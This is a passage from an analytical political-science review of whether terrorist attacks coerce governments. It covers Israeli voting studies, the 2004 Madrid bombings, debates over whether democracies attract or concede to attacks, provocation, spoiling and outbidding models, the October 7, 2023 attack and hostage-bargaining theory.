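Gould and Klor also find that local deaths raised support for the right, by an estimated 3 percentage points or so at the national death rate of 2003. They argue that this is consistent with greater willingness to concede because the parties had also moved. In 1988 the platform of Likud, the main right-wing party, rejected any division of the land and any Palestinian state. By 2009 Likud was offering territorial concessions in return for a reliable peace. This was arguably more dovish than the 1988 position of the left-wing Labor party, which had ruled out a separate state between Israel and Jordan. A voter who had come to favour giving up land could therefore still vote for the right.

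Gould and Klor suggest that such a person prefers the right to the left because attacks make security the main issue, and voters trust the right more on security. The right can then move towards the centre on territory without losing that advantage.

The account is plausible, but the local comparisons support only part of it. Likud had the same platform in Haifa as in Jerusalem, so the year effects absorb its change of position, and comparing localities cannot show whether attacks caused it. The evidence that they did is that the change happened during a violent period, but the other pressures that led Israel to the Oslo Accords were also present then.

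Gould and Klor also find that attacks mainly changed the votes of secular Israelis, highly educated Israelis and those without an Asian or African background, but changed opinions about territory most among right-leaning groups. They infer that left-leaning voters switched to right-wing parties because those parties had moved closer to their views. This pattern is fragile. When they allow each subdistrict its own trend and add more local characteristics, the effect on the votes of highly educated Israelis becomes slightly negative and the effect for those without an Asian or African background falls almost to zero, though the overall effect barely changes.

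In a summary for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Klor writes that terror campaigns tend to backfire because they help hawkish parties, but also that they lead to territorial concessions by creating pressure within the electorate. Both can be true if hawkish parties end up making the concessions.

In the January 2003 election, Labor leader Amram Mitzna proposed leaving Gaza unilaterally if talks failed. Likud leader Ariel Sharon rejected the idea and won easily, but before the end of the year he announced a unilateral withdrawal, which he carried out in 2005. Gould and Klor treat this as the best example of attacks changing policy. It fits their account, but someone who knew only the 2003 election result would have predicted the opposite. A group hoping to win concessions through Israeli elections would have had no good way to tell whether its attacks were helping.

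### Madrid, March 2004

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Three days later Spain held a parliamentary election. The governing People's Party, which had sent troops to Iraq, fell from 44.5 percent of the vote in 2000 to 37.7 percent, and the opposition Socialists rose from 34.2 to 42.6. The new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, ordered the troops home in April, and they were out by the end of May.

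The sequence doesn't establish whether the bombs changed the result, although it looks like a textbook success. Studies based on post-election surveys contradicted one another, and people's memories of why they voted as they did are poor evidence. Montalvo (2011), in *Voting after the Bombings*, used the ballots instead. Some absentee voters had already voted when the bombs went off, so the attack could not have influenced them. Montalvo compared how their support for each party had changed since 2000 with the change among people who voted on election day. If the government had lost 2 points among the early voters and 7 among the others, for example, the method would attribute the 5-point difference to the attack. He found that the bombings hurt the government and helped the Socialists.

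The estimate assumes that voting in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the attack. Absentee voters are a small and unusual part of the electorate, and anything else that changed minds in the last days of the campaign would also be counted as an effect of the bombs. But little else happened in those days that could have had a similar effect, and Montalvo's approach is more convincing than asking voters afterwards whether the attack changed their vote.

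Even if the attack decided the election, voters may have been reacting to the government's handling of it rather than conceding anything to the attackers. The government blamed ETA within hours and persuaded the United Nations Security Council to condemn ETA that same day. It kept blaming ETA as evidence against Islamists accumulated. The day before the vote, police arrested several suspects, including three Moroccans, and crowds gathered outside the governing party's offices to demand the truth. Many Spaniards thought the government was hiding the culprits' identity because an attack by al-Qaida's sympathisers would draw attention to the unpopular war in Iraq, while an attack by ETA would help the governing party, which was known for its hard line on Basque separatism.

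On this account, voters punished the government for dishonesty, and it would have lost fewer votes if it had told them what it knew. Montalvo's comparison cannot test this, because everyone who voted after the bombings also lived through the three days of official statements. No one can show that voters' views about the war changed either, since polls in 2003 had already found that about nine in ten Spaniards opposed it. The attack may have brought some of these opponents to the polls, as turnout rose from 69 to 76 percent.

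Long before the bombings, Zapatero had promised to bring the troops home unless the United Nations took charge in Iraq. The election therefore replaced a government that valued the deployment highly with one that valued it very little. If the bombings caused that change, they caused the withdrawal, whatever voters' reasons were. An attacker could hardly count on repeating this, because it required an election three days away, an opposition already committed to withdrawal, a public that already favored it, and a government that mishandled the crisis.

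The promise to withdraw Spanish troops from Iraq also gave voters little assurance that the attacks would stop. On April 2, after the Socialists had won and Zapatero had repeated the promise, railway workers found another bomb on the high-speed line between Madrid and Seville.

Attacks can also help a political cause without an attempt to coerce the people who vote for it. Sabet, Liebald and Friebel (2025) compared German municipalities where terrorist attacks succeeded with those where they failed, reasoning that an attack's success is largely a matter of luck. Successful attacks raised the vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany in state elections. Most of the attackers were right-wing extremists and their victims were mostly migrants, so voters moved towards a party that wants less immigration after attacks on immigrants. Few of those voters had reason to fear being attacked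 themselves, which suggests that not every shift in the attackers' direction is a concession made under threat.

### Israeli opinion since October 2023

After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, Israeli support for a Palestinian state fell. In Gallup interviews between October and December of that year, 25 percent of Israelis favoured a Palestinian state alongside Israel and 65 percent opposed one. In 2012, 61 percent had been in favour and 30 percent against.

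That comparison makes the attack look more influential than it was, because much of the decline came earlier. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Israelis who thought Israel and an independent Palestinian state could find a way to coexist peacefully fell from 50 percent in 2013 to 35 percent in the spring of 2023, months before the attack. It then fell to 26 percent in the spring of 2024 and 21 percent in early 2025. Pew's question is more about assurance of peace than about territory, and people who expect no peace from a Palestinian state have little to gain by accepting one.

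These polls have no comparison group, and they can't separate the effect of the attack from the effects of the hostage crisis and the long war that followed. But they do measure the nationwide reaction, which Gould and Klor's year effects remove, and after October 2023 that reaction was against the concession.

Their formula cannot predict the effect of an attack this large. The attack killed roughly 800 civilians, nearly all of them in southern Israel. That is more than half a death per 1,000 residents of the country's Southern District, about five times the highest value in the 1988–2006 data. At that rate, the formula gives a fall in support of several hundred percentage points, which is impossible.

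## Whether democracies are easier to coerce

By Pape's count, every state that suicide campaigns targeted between 1980 and 2001, including Israel, was a democracy. This does not show that elections make a government easy to coerce. Groups might attack democracies more often, or believe that democracies are weak, without democracies conceding more, so each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The number of attacks a government suffers is a poor guide to how easily it gives in. In Lapan and Sandler's model, a government that knows it faces a strong group concedes at once and suffers no attacks, so the easiest government to coerce could also look like the safest. *Is Terrorism Still a Democratic Phenomenon?* (Chenoweth 2012) reviews the argument that democracies suffer more terrorism because so many parties and institutions can block a change of policy that some groups seeking change give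 up on politics and turn to violence. If that is right, groups attack democracies partly because democracies find it hard to concede.

### What elections do to the bargain

Elections could make a government expect more harm from refusing a terrorist group's demands. Voters suffer the attacks and can remove leaders who fail to stop them, while an autocrat can ignore civilian deaths as long as the army stays loyal. Pape adds that democracies tend to hold back when they retaliate. Nearly any state could destroy the community a terrorist group comes from, so the group needs some confidence that the state won't. A free press also spreads fear and the group's demands to people far from the attack.

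But elections could also make it riskier for leaders to concede. Voters may punish a leader for looking weak, and attacks on Israelis moved votes towards the parties least inclined to compromise. Citizens who think their government is legitimate are more willing to tell the police what they know, which makes attacks harder to carry out. People in democracies also have peaceful ways to press a grievance, so fewer of them may be willing to shelter the attackers.

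We can't tell from theory alone which effects are larger. Some of the supposed weaknesses of democracies also don't always apply or lead to frequent attacks. Chenoweth notes that British governments have repeatedly adopted emergency powers since the 1920s with almost no resistance from parliament or the courts. Canada, Switzerland and Australia have free presses and few attacks. The United States kept the best possible civil liberties score from 1973 to 2011, while the number of attacks there rose and fell.

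### What attackers believe

Pape concedes that there is "little evidence that democracies are easier to coerce", citing a study of aerial bombing by Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter. He argues that the image of democracies as soft targets matters anyway, because groups act on what they believe. His position is coherent, and some leaders, including Aweis of the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades and bin Laden, did describe democracies as soft targets.

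Such statements show that these men expected violence to work against Israel or the United States, but not that they would have expected less from attacking a dictatorship. Most groups could not choose which kind of government to fight. The Tamil Tigers fought Sri Lanka because the Tamils lived there, and they might well have fought it under a military government too.

Pape's best comparison is between Turkey and Iraq. Kurdish groups used suicide attacks only against Turkey, even though Iraq treated its Kurds far more brutally, which fits the idea that attackers prefer a restrained opponent. But when the PKK began its suicide attacks in 1996, most Iraqi Kurds already lived in an autonomous zone that Western aircraft protected, so they had much less reason to try to coerce Baghdad.

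Chenoweth rejects the idea that groups choose democracies because they are easy to coerce, arguing that terrorism almost never succeeds, even against democracies. This is a good objection to the claim that democracies concede, but a weaker one to the claim that groups target democracies because they expect concessions, since that expectation could be mistaken.

### Suicide attacks by type of regime

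Wade and Reiter (2007), in *Does Democracy Matter?*, tested whether democracies attract more suicide attacks. They merged Pape's list with one by Ami Pedahzur, for a total of 443 attacks from 1980 to 2003. They analyzed each country in each year, including countries with no suicide attacks, which Pape's list leaves out. About 98 percent of the 3,633 country-years had no suicide attack.

They measured regime type mainly with the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. About a third of the country-years fell into each of its three categories.

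| | Free | Partly free | Not free | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks by the state they targeted | 241 | 130 | 10 | 62 |
| Attacks by the state they took place in | 174 | 204 | 65 | 0 |

The 371 attacks in the top row support Pape less strongly than they seem to, because most came from a few long conflicts and so were far from separate decisions to strike a free or partly free state. Wade and Reiter found no general relationship between regime type and suicide attacks after controlling for population, economic development, a Muslim majority, the age of the regime, and earlier attacks in the country and worldwide. A second measure of democracy gave much the same result.

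Wade and Reiter found slightly more support for Pape's narrower claim, that groups attack democracies they see as occupiers. As a proxy for occupation, they counted minorities whose religion differed from the majority's and that had either mobilised politically or been harmed or favoured by systematic discrimination. The estimated chance that suicide attackers would target a free state in a given year rose from 0.35 percent with one such minority to 0.59 percent with four. In states that were not free, having more of these minorities did not bring more attacks. Population had a much larger effect, raising the chance from 0.46 percent in a state of average population to 2.98 percent in a very populous one.

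The main result does not rule out an effect of regime type. Only 75 country-years had any attack on the state concerned. In one of the main models, the 95 percent confidence interval for states that were not free and had no such minorities runs from about half to more than five times the odds of attack in a comparable free state. The control for a country's earlier attacks is also debatable, because if democracy attracted those attacks, the control would absorb part of democracy's effect on later ones. The study does establish that Pape's evidence is too thin to support his claim.

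### Whether Russia, Turkey and Sri Lanka count

Pape calls a state a democracy if it elects its chief executive and legislature, has more than one party, and has had at least one peaceful transfer of power. Sri Lanka met these criteria from 1950, Turkey from 1983 and Russia from 1993, but Freedom House rated all three only partly free during the campaigns. Pape replies that terrorism itself lowers a country's rating, which is fair, since governments often respond to bombings with emergency laws.

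The better definition of democracy depends on why democracies would be easier to coerce. Elections are the right test if the reason is that voters can remove leaders, but civil liberties matter more if the reason is restraint or a free press. Russia is a poor example of restraint, given its bombardment of the Chechen capital, Grozny, in 1999 and 2000.

By the Freedom House ratings, six of Pape's 16 campaigns, which account for nearly half of the attacks across all 16, were not against democracies. The claim that every target was a democracy then has to be reduced to the much weaker, though still interesting, claim that no target was a full autocracy.

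Wade and Reiter's results also depend somewhat on how regimes are classified. Under another common cut-off, Turkey, Pakistan, India in the 1990s and Russia after 1999 count as democracies rather than mixed regimes. Some estimates for mixed regimes then become statistically significant, though the effects remain tiny. Wade and Reiter also question how Pape's later list assigns targets. The list treats al-Qaida's attacks on a Tunisian synagogue in 2002 and a housing compound in Riyadh in 2003 as attacks on the United States, although both took place in autocracies.

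### Attacks that stay out of the news

Researchers take most of their data on terrorism from news reports, and an autocracy can keep a bombing out of the newspapers. If a democracy and an autocracy each suffer 100 bombings, but the press reports 95 in the democracy and 50 in the autocracy, the democracy will appear to suffer almost twice as much terrorism. Drakos and Gofas (2006), in *The Devil You Know but Are Afraid to Face*, warned that this bias might distort existing findings. Drakos (2007), in *The size of under-reporting bias in recorded transnational terrorist activity*, estimated the size of the bias from the relationships between terrorism, regime type and press freedom, and concluded that it was "quite sizable".

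Chenoweth doubts that underreporting in autocracies explains why databases show more terrorism in democracies. Researchers often uncover other kinds of hidden violence once a regime opens its archives, but nobody has produced a set of terrorist attacks that the databases missed. The Global Terrorism Database, the most comprehensive of them, contains far more attacks in autocracies than the database researchers used to rely on, and it still shows more terrorism in democracies.

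Autocracies would have to hide a very large share of attacks for underreporting to explain the whole difference between them and democracies. Chenoweth found that between 1990 and 2010 democracies suffered terrorism at more than three times the rate of autocracies. If democracies reported every attack, autocracies would have to hide more than two thirds of theirs to account for that gap. To match the 241 suicide attacks on free states, they would have to hide about 96 percent of theirs, and Wade and Reiter think suicide attacks are usually too spectacular to conceal. Any concealment would also make democracies look like more frequent targets than they are, which strengthens Wade and Reiter's finding that democracy had no general effect.

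An autocrat who pays off a group or frees its prisoners may never announce it, so a list of concessions drawn from the news could make democracies look easier to coerce even if they are not.

### How the pattern changed

Several studies of the years from 1968 to 1997 found more attacks in democracies than elsewhere. *Terrorism and Democracy* (Chenoweth 2013) shows that the number of attacks varied widely among democracies. Rich, established democracies generally had little chronic terrorism, though foreign groups often attacked those that intervened militarily or occupied territory abroad. Domestic attacks were common in poor democracies with territorial conflicts and in countries in transition, whose institutions mixed democratic and autocratic features.

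From about 2003, however, attacks rose steeply in what political scientists call anocracies, states with weak or half-democratic institutions. Of the 25 country-years with the most attacks between 1990 and 2010, Chenoweth classes 13 as anocracies, and 12 of those 13 are for Iraq, Afghanistan or Pakistan. Outside these three countries, anocracies had no more terrorism than before. The rise was therefore due more to two American-led wars and their effects on Pakistan than to any general change in how groups choose targets. Some of the attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan may also have been insurgent attacks on troops that the press called terrorism.

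*Regime Type and Terrorist Attacks* (Kingma, Cramer and Chenoweth 2015) reports that attacks fall in democracies and rise modestly in autocracies. *Fighting Terrorism* (Magen 2018) extends the count to 2016 and divides regimes into finer categories. Magen defines polyarchies as regimes that hold fair elections and protect free speech and association, and liberal democracies as those that also guarantee equality before the law.

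| Regime type | Attacks in 2002 | Attacks in 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal democracy | 125 | 338 |
| Polyarchy | 103 | 118 |
| Fair elections, weaker liberties | 224 | 1,043 |
| Competitive but flawed elections | 222 | 2,215 |
| Autocracy with several parties | 489 | 8,750 |
| Closed autocracy | 11 | 793 |

Since 2001, terrorism has killed an average of 6.7 people a year in liberal democracies and 57.2 in closed autocracies.

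These totals are not adjusted for the number of countries in each category, and when a country changes category, its attacks move with it. Magen says he set aside the most fragile states, but he names Somalia and Sudan, both on his list of fragile states, among the main sources of the rise in attacks in closed autocracies. Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, because smartphones have made attacks harder to hide.

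Established democracies also fare better in other comparisons. Brookings (2017) puts their death rate per person from transnational terrorism at 24 to 63 percent of the rate in nondemocracies, though it calls other indicators mixed. The economist Alberto Abadie found in *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* that countries with an intermediate level of freedom were the most prone to terrorist attacks.

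Magen concludes that freedom protects countries by giving people peaceful ways to pursue grievances, and he expects more terrorism wherever democracy declines far enough. But Lott, Croissant and Trinn (2023), in *Ambivalent Effect of Autocratization*, found that domestic terrorism fell in the short term when democracy eroded, using data on 182 countries from 1970 to 2020. Their design is better suited to the question because it follows changes within countries instead of comparing different countries, such as Norway and Pakistan. Both could still be right if repression suppresses attacks at first and produces more grievances later.

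### What governments conceded

Most of this research counts attacks and deaths, which leaves the claim about concessions largely untested. Abrahms addressed it in *Why Democracies Make Superior Counterterrorists* (2007), comparing countries by their level of freedom. He found that freer countries suffered fewer attacks and deaths and were less likely to concede, especially on the issues that mattered most to them. The three successes in his 2006 study all came against elected governments, but three cases are too few to compare regimes.

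Pape's completed campaigns offer another rough check. Sorted by the target's Freedom House rating, they look like this:

| Target | Campaigns | Followed by a concession | Clearly due to pressure, in Pape's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free (Israel; the United States and France) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Partly free (Sri Lanka, Turkey) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Not free | 0 | – | – |

By the broader count, the freer states conceded much more often, though chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in five. By the stricter count, the rates are almost equal, at 29 percent for the freer states and 25 percent for the less free ones. Six of the seven campaigns against free states targeted Israel, mostly over land outside its recognised borders, while Sri Lanka and Turkey faced demands over their own territory. The table includes no autocracies, so it can't show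 whether democracies concede more than autocracies do.

Thomas's results on African civil wars don't show whether democracies are easier to coerce, because the main comparison is between more and fewer rebel attacks, not between elected and unelected governments.

A useful test would compare autocracies and democracies that faced similar demands from similar groups. It would also have to account for differences among autocracies. Kingma and colleagues note that these vary in their ability to repress or buy off opponents and in how much they fear looking weak. Even a single country can respond in opposite ways. Russia was partly free both in 1995, when it agreed to talks after Budyonnovsk, and in 1999, when it responded to the apartment bombings with war.

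## Provoking overreaction, wrecking peace talks and competing with rivals

A government that answers a bombing with war has refused the attackers' demand, but the war may still help them. Kydd and Walter's strategies of provocation, spoiling and outbidding can succeed without any concession. Provocation works by changing the beliefs of the population the group claims to represent, spoiling by changing those of a government negotiating with the group's moderate rivals, and outbidding by changing those of supporters choosing between armed groups.

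### How a harsh response can win supporters for the attackers

Radical groups usually hate the government much more than the people they claim to represent do, and they use provocation to close that gap. Kydd and Walter give ETA as an example. For years the Spanish government responded to ETA's attacks by repressing the Basque community, and many Basques came to oppose the government even though they didn't approve of the attacks.

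Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson (2007), in *The Propaganda of the Deed*, model a contest between an extremist faction and a moderate one for the support of a population that is unsure of the government's motives. After an attack, the government can target only the attackers or respond indiscriminately. If it responds indiscriminately when it could have targeted only the attackers, people conclude that it cares little about their welfare. They then expect little from a settlement with it, so the moderates lose support to the extremists.

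Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose people initially see a 30 percent chance that the government is indifferent to them. An indifferent government would respond indiscriminately with probability 0.7. A concerned one would do so with probability 0.2, because it sometimes lacks the intelligence to do better. After an indiscriminate response, Bayes' rule gives

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6

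Anyone willing to back the extremists if the government seemed more likely than not to be indifferent would now do so. But a targeted response would lower the estimated probability of indifference to about 0.14, so the attack would have improved the government's reputation. In this example, the attackers get the response they want only 35 percent of the time.

The lesson people draw also depends on what the government could do. If everyone knows that the government does not know where the attackers are, so that even a concerned government would respond indiscriminately with probability 0.6, the estimate rises only from 30 to 33 percent.

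Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson describe another way a crackdown can radicalise people, even if they learn nothing new about the government from it. The crackdown damages the economy, and people who have lost their livelihoods have less to lose by supporting a fight. A government would still face this problem even if it could justify its methods convincingly.

Kydd and Walter expect provocation to work only against governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the group's community, and one firmly committed to the rule of law will not overreact. Governments in between may overreact even when they know the group wants them to, because frightened voters can see an invasion but not the infiltration of cells or the sharing of intelligence. A large operation can also be the right choice if it destroys the group's leadership, even if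 it radicalises some moderates.

It is hard to tell whether attackers wanted the response they got. Bin Laden boasted in 2004 that al-Qaida had found it "easy for us to provoke this administration", and Kydd and Walter cite reports that the invasion of Iraq had helped the group recruit and raise money. But before September 11 he had called the United States a country that retreats when it is hurt, and by 2004 he had good reason to present the wars as his plan. Members of the Bush administration had already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein before the attacks. Carter (2016), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*, points out that groups may choose their tactics to avoid a forceful response as well as to provoke one, so the response alone is poor evidence of what a group intended.

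Some evidence suggests that repression helps attackers. In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth studied Israeli actions towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004 and found that repressive actions were either unrelated to later terrorism or followed by more of it. But Israel may have cracked down when it expected more attacks, which would produce the same pattern. Polo and González argue that terrorism in civil wars can mobilise support when it provokes indiscriminate repression.

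Greater support is still a long way from victory. ETA had committed supporters for decades, and it disbanded in 2018 without a Basque state.

### How attacks make a government distrust its partner

Spoilers want to convince a government close to a peace deal that its moderate partner cannot or will not restrain them. The government has difficulty judging its partner because it sees the attacks but not how hard the partner tried to prevent them.

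Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, find that extremists are most likely to succeed in wrecking peace talks when the government thinks the moderates on the other side are strong. If the moderates could have stopped an attack, their failure to do so is evidence of bad faith, whereas weak moderates may have been unable to stop it even if they wanted peace.

Suppose a deal is worth 30 to the government if its partner keeps it, and costs 70 if the partner uses it to resume the war from a better position. If t is the probability that the partner is sincere, the government should go ahead when

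30t > 70(1 − t)

which means that t must exceed 0.7. The government starts at 0.8. Suppose the partner is strong, so that an attack gets through with probability 0.2 if the partner is sincere and 0.8 if it isn't. After one attack, the government's trust falls to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

and it abandons the deal. Half of the partners it abandons in this way were sincere.

If the partner is weak, an attack might get through with probability 0.7 even though the partner is sincere. One attack then lowers trust only to about 0.78, and trust falls below 0.7 only after five attacks.

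The example makes weak partners look better than they are, because a deal with someone who can't stop the attacks is also worth less. If its value falls from 30 to 15, the government needs t to be above 0.82 and would refuse at the outset. Moderates therefore have to look strong enough to be worth a deal, but looking strong also makes them vulnerable to spoilers.

Kydd and Walter apply the argument to Yasser Arafat, leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization. Israel kept withdrawing under the Oslo Accords after the Hamas bombings of 1994 and 1995. In January 1996 Arafat won the Palestinian presidency by a huge margin, and when Hamas struck again weeks later, many Israelis concluded that he could have stopped the attacks but chose not to. That May they narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, who had opposed the accords. The timing fits the theory, but the 1996 attacks were also deadlier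 and closer to an election than most earlier ones. The attacks slowed the peace process but did not end it, since Netanyahu signed agreements for further withdrawals in 1997 and 1998.

*Sabotaging the Peace* also counts 14 peace agreements in civil wars between 1988 and 1998. The parties carried out 25 percent of the agreements accompanied by terrorist violence and 60 percent of the others. With only 14 agreements, those figures must be one of four and six of ten, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 28 percent of the time. Extremists may also prefer to attack agreements that are already in trouble. The count is consistent with successful spoiling but too small to establish it.

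Some peace agreements survive deadly attacks. In August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, the Real IRA killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh. The bombers had left the IRA because they rejected its ceasefire, and the leaders of Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, condemned them. The bombing was therefore weak evidence that the IRA would break its word.

Governments and mediators can make trust less important. Kydd and Walter recommend that outsiders monitor both sides, so that a government has better evidence for judging its partner than the number of bombings, and that they enforce the terms if possible. Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, goes further, calling the role of such outside "custodians of peace" the crucial difference between spoilers who fail and spoilers who succeed. Using a global dataset he built, Andrew Reiter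 (2016) found that spoiling threatens peace only under specific conditions. He adds that spoiling often exposes flaws in an agreement, so some deals that spoilers seem to wreck may have been failing anyway.

### Competing for the same supporters

Outbidding is aimed at the group's own public, which has to choose between rival organisations without knowing which would represent it best. Kydd and Walter describe the choice as one between zealots and sellouts. An attack requires sacrifice, so it suggests that the group will not sell out. Even people who are more moderate than the group may want it to represent them, because a negotiator who rejects poor offers may get better ones. The risk is that the zealots will drag the public into a war it loses.

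The enemy government hardly matters here, which is why outbidding can explain attacks that continue for years without winning anything from it.

The political scientist Mia Bloom developed the argument in *Dying to Kill* (2005), largely from the second intifada. On her account, outbidding depends on a public that already favours violence. In the mid-1990s, when many Palestinians still had hopes for the peace process, most disapproved of suicide bombings, and Hamas risked losing support by carrying them out. After the talks collapsed in 2000, large majorities approved. The Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades and the Marxist Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine then took up the tactic, and several groups sometimes claimed the same bombing.

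Hamas went on to win the Palestinian parliamentary election of January 2006 and seized Gaza from Fatah in June 2007. This is about as much as a group can gain by outbidding its rivals, and it required no Israeli concession. But voters were also tired of corruption in Fatah, and Hamas ran clinics and charities in addition to its bombing campaigns.

Michael Findley and Joseph Young (2012) tested whether the pattern holds more widely. If it does, countries with more competing armed groups should have more terrorism, and perhaps more suicide attacks in particular. They found little support for either prediction in worldwide data from 1970 to 2004. But Conrad and Spaniel (2021), in *The Evidence*, used data from 1970 to 2015 and found that a larger number of active groups was associated with more violence. Conrad and Greene argue that most tests have measured the wrong thing, because competition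 should affect the kind of violence more than the amount. A group that wants to stand out might carry out fewer attacks but choose more shocking ones.

The number of groups is also a poor measure of competition. A weak state may have many armed groups and many attacks simply because it cannot suppress either.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025), in *Tug of War*, avoid this problem by modelling a single rivalry, between Hamas and Fatah, with monthly data on attacks and Palestinian opinion from 1994 to 2018. Each month, each group decides whether to attack. Attacks are costly, but they pull public support towards the group that carries them out:

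expected support next month = constant + carry-over from this month + effect of a Hamas attack + effect of a Fatah attack

Support here means Fatah's popularity relative to Hamas's, so a Fatah attack should raise it and a Hamas attack should lower it. The estimates showed this pattern, although the method did not guarantee it.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then used the fitted model to estimate what each group would have done if its rival had never attacked. Competition from Hamas made Fatah 34 percent more violent, but between 1994 and 2001 competition from Fatah made Hamas 4 percent less violent. Fatah was far more popular in those years and gained more support from each attack, so Hamas had less reason to spend resources on a contest it was losing. After 2001, when the two were more evenly matched, competition made Hamas more violent too.

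The 4 percent effect is small, and it depends on the model being right about something nobody observed. Still, the study offers a good explanation for the contradictory results across countries. Competition can raise violence in one rivalry and lower it in another, so an average over both may show no effect. A null result like Findley and Young's therefore cannot refute outbidding. Supporters of the theory also can't count every positive correlation as evidence for it, since a negative one would have fit the theory equally well.

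Kydd and Walter suggest that governments can undercut outbidding by making concessions to nonviolent groups, so that people see moderation produce results. But these concessions can also encourage spoiling, because extremists have a reason to attack a deal that strengthens moderates.

### The attack of October 7, 2023

Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023 involved all three strategies as well as an attempt at ordinary coercion. Fighters led by Hamas crossed from Gaza into Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. That morning Mohammed Deif, the commander of Hamas's armed wing, presented the attack as a response to the occupation, the blockade of Gaza, the treatment of Palestinian prisoners and Israeli conduct at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. He called on Palestinians elsewhere and on Hamas's allies to join in. In a document published in January 2024, Hamas described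 the attack as a step towards ending the occupation and winning independence.

The leaders may also have wanted to wreck a diplomatic deal. In September 2023 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said his country was getting closer every day to establishing relations with Israel. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on minutes that the Israeli army said it had found in Gaza. According to the minutes, Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, told colleagues on October 2, 2023, that stopping this deal would take an extraordinary act.

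Israel bombed Gaza from the first day and invaded on October 27, 2023. It killed Deif in July 2024 and Sinwar that October. By the end of November 2025, Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians in its totals, had counted more than 70,000 dead. Most of the hostages who survived came home in three exchanges:

| Truce | Hostages | Palestinian prisoners freed |
| --- | --- | --- |
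| November 24–30, 2023 | 105 | 240 |
| January 19–March 18, 2025 | 33 Israelis, eight of them dead, and five Thais | Roughly 1,800 |
| From October 10, 2025 | 20 alive, and the remains of 28 by January 26, 2026 | Nearly 2,000 |

The prisoner releases are the clearest concessions Hamas won from Israel, but they are smaller than they look. Of the prisoners freed in October 2025, about 1,700 were Gazans whom Israel had detained during the war, and only 250 were serving life or other long sentences.

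Those who regard the attack as a success point mainly to its effects outside Israel. Khalil al-Hayya, a Hamas leader, told the *New York Times* in November 2023 that it had succeeded in "putting the Palestinian issue back on the table". In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu. Britain, Canada, Australia and Portugal recognised a Palestinian state on September 21, 2025, and France did so the next day, bringing the total to at least 157 of the 193 UN members. Another Hamas official, Ghazi Hamad, had already called such recognition one of the "fruits of October 7".

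If that is right, provocation worked, but on a different audience from the one in Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson's model. These governments recognized a Palestinian state largely because of Israel's conduct of the war and the hunger in Gaza. They insisted that they were not rewarding Hamas, and several said that it could have no part in governing the new state. Recognition changed nothing on the ground, and Israel, the only government that could end the occupation, became more opposed to a Palestinian state. In July 2024 its parliament voted 68 to 9 against one, and public support for one fell as well.

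The Saudi deal did stall, because the war made it politically harder for the Saudi government to accept. This differs from the mechanism in *Sabotaging the Peace*, since the attack gave Israel no reason to distrust Saudi Arabia. In February 2024 the Saudi government announced that it would not establish relations with Israel without an independent Palestinian state. In November 2025 the crown prince said that he still wanted an agreement but needed a clear path to such a state. The result looks like a delay and stiffer Saudi terms, which is a real but reversible gain for a spoiler.

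Hamas also gained on Fatah at first. According to the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, a polling institute in Ramallah, support for Hamas in the West Bank rose from 12 percent in September 2023 to 44 percent that December. In Gaza, which was being bombed, it rose only from 38 to 42 percent. The first exchange had just returned many prisoners to the West Bank, which may explain part of the difference. The share of Palestinians who thought the decision to attack was correct later fell, from 72 percent in December 2023 to 50 percent in May 2025, and in Gaza from 57 to 37 percent. Polling in a war zone is difficult, but these figures suggest that being bombed does not reliably drive people towards the group that provoked the bombing.

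By the end of January 2026, the attack had mostly failed to achieve Hamas's stated aims. Israel held more than half of Gaza, where it had kept no permanent troops before the attack, and the blockade remained. Hamas ran the rest and had not given up its weapons. In November 2025, the United Nations Security Council had endorsed an American plan that mentioned a possible path to Palestinian statehood but required Hamas to disarm and leave government. The Palestinian cause could therefore still gain from what followed the attack while Hamas lost.

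## Refusing concessions in public and negotiating in secret

Israel freed thousands of prisoners to recover its hostages from Hamas. The United States and Britain say they would refuse such a trade. They argue that groups have no reason to carry out an attack if they expect to gain nothing from it, so refusing to trade for current hostages protects other people from being kidnapped later.

### When a promise to refuse deters

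Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit in advance never to negotiate. The government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects how often hostage-takings succeed. A terrorist group then decides whether to attempt one. If it succeeds, the government decides whether to give in.

Some invented numbers show what the promise has to achieve. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. The group gains 100 if the government concedes, loses 10 if it holds hostages and the government refuses, and loses 30 if the attempt fails. If p is the probability that the government gives in, the group expects

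0.5 × [100p − 10(1 − p)] − 0.5 × 30 = 55p − 20

The group attacks only if p, the probability it assigns to a concession, is above about 0.36, so the promise deters it only if it is at least about 64 percent sure that the government will refuse. Better security raises the threshold for attacking considerably. If only one attempt in four succeeds, the group needs to be 91 percent sure of a concession before it attacks.

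But suppose the group values publicity so highly that its net gain is 40 even when the government refuses. With half of all attempts succeeding, its expected payoff is now 30p + 5. This is positive even if p is zero, so no promise to refuse can deter the group.

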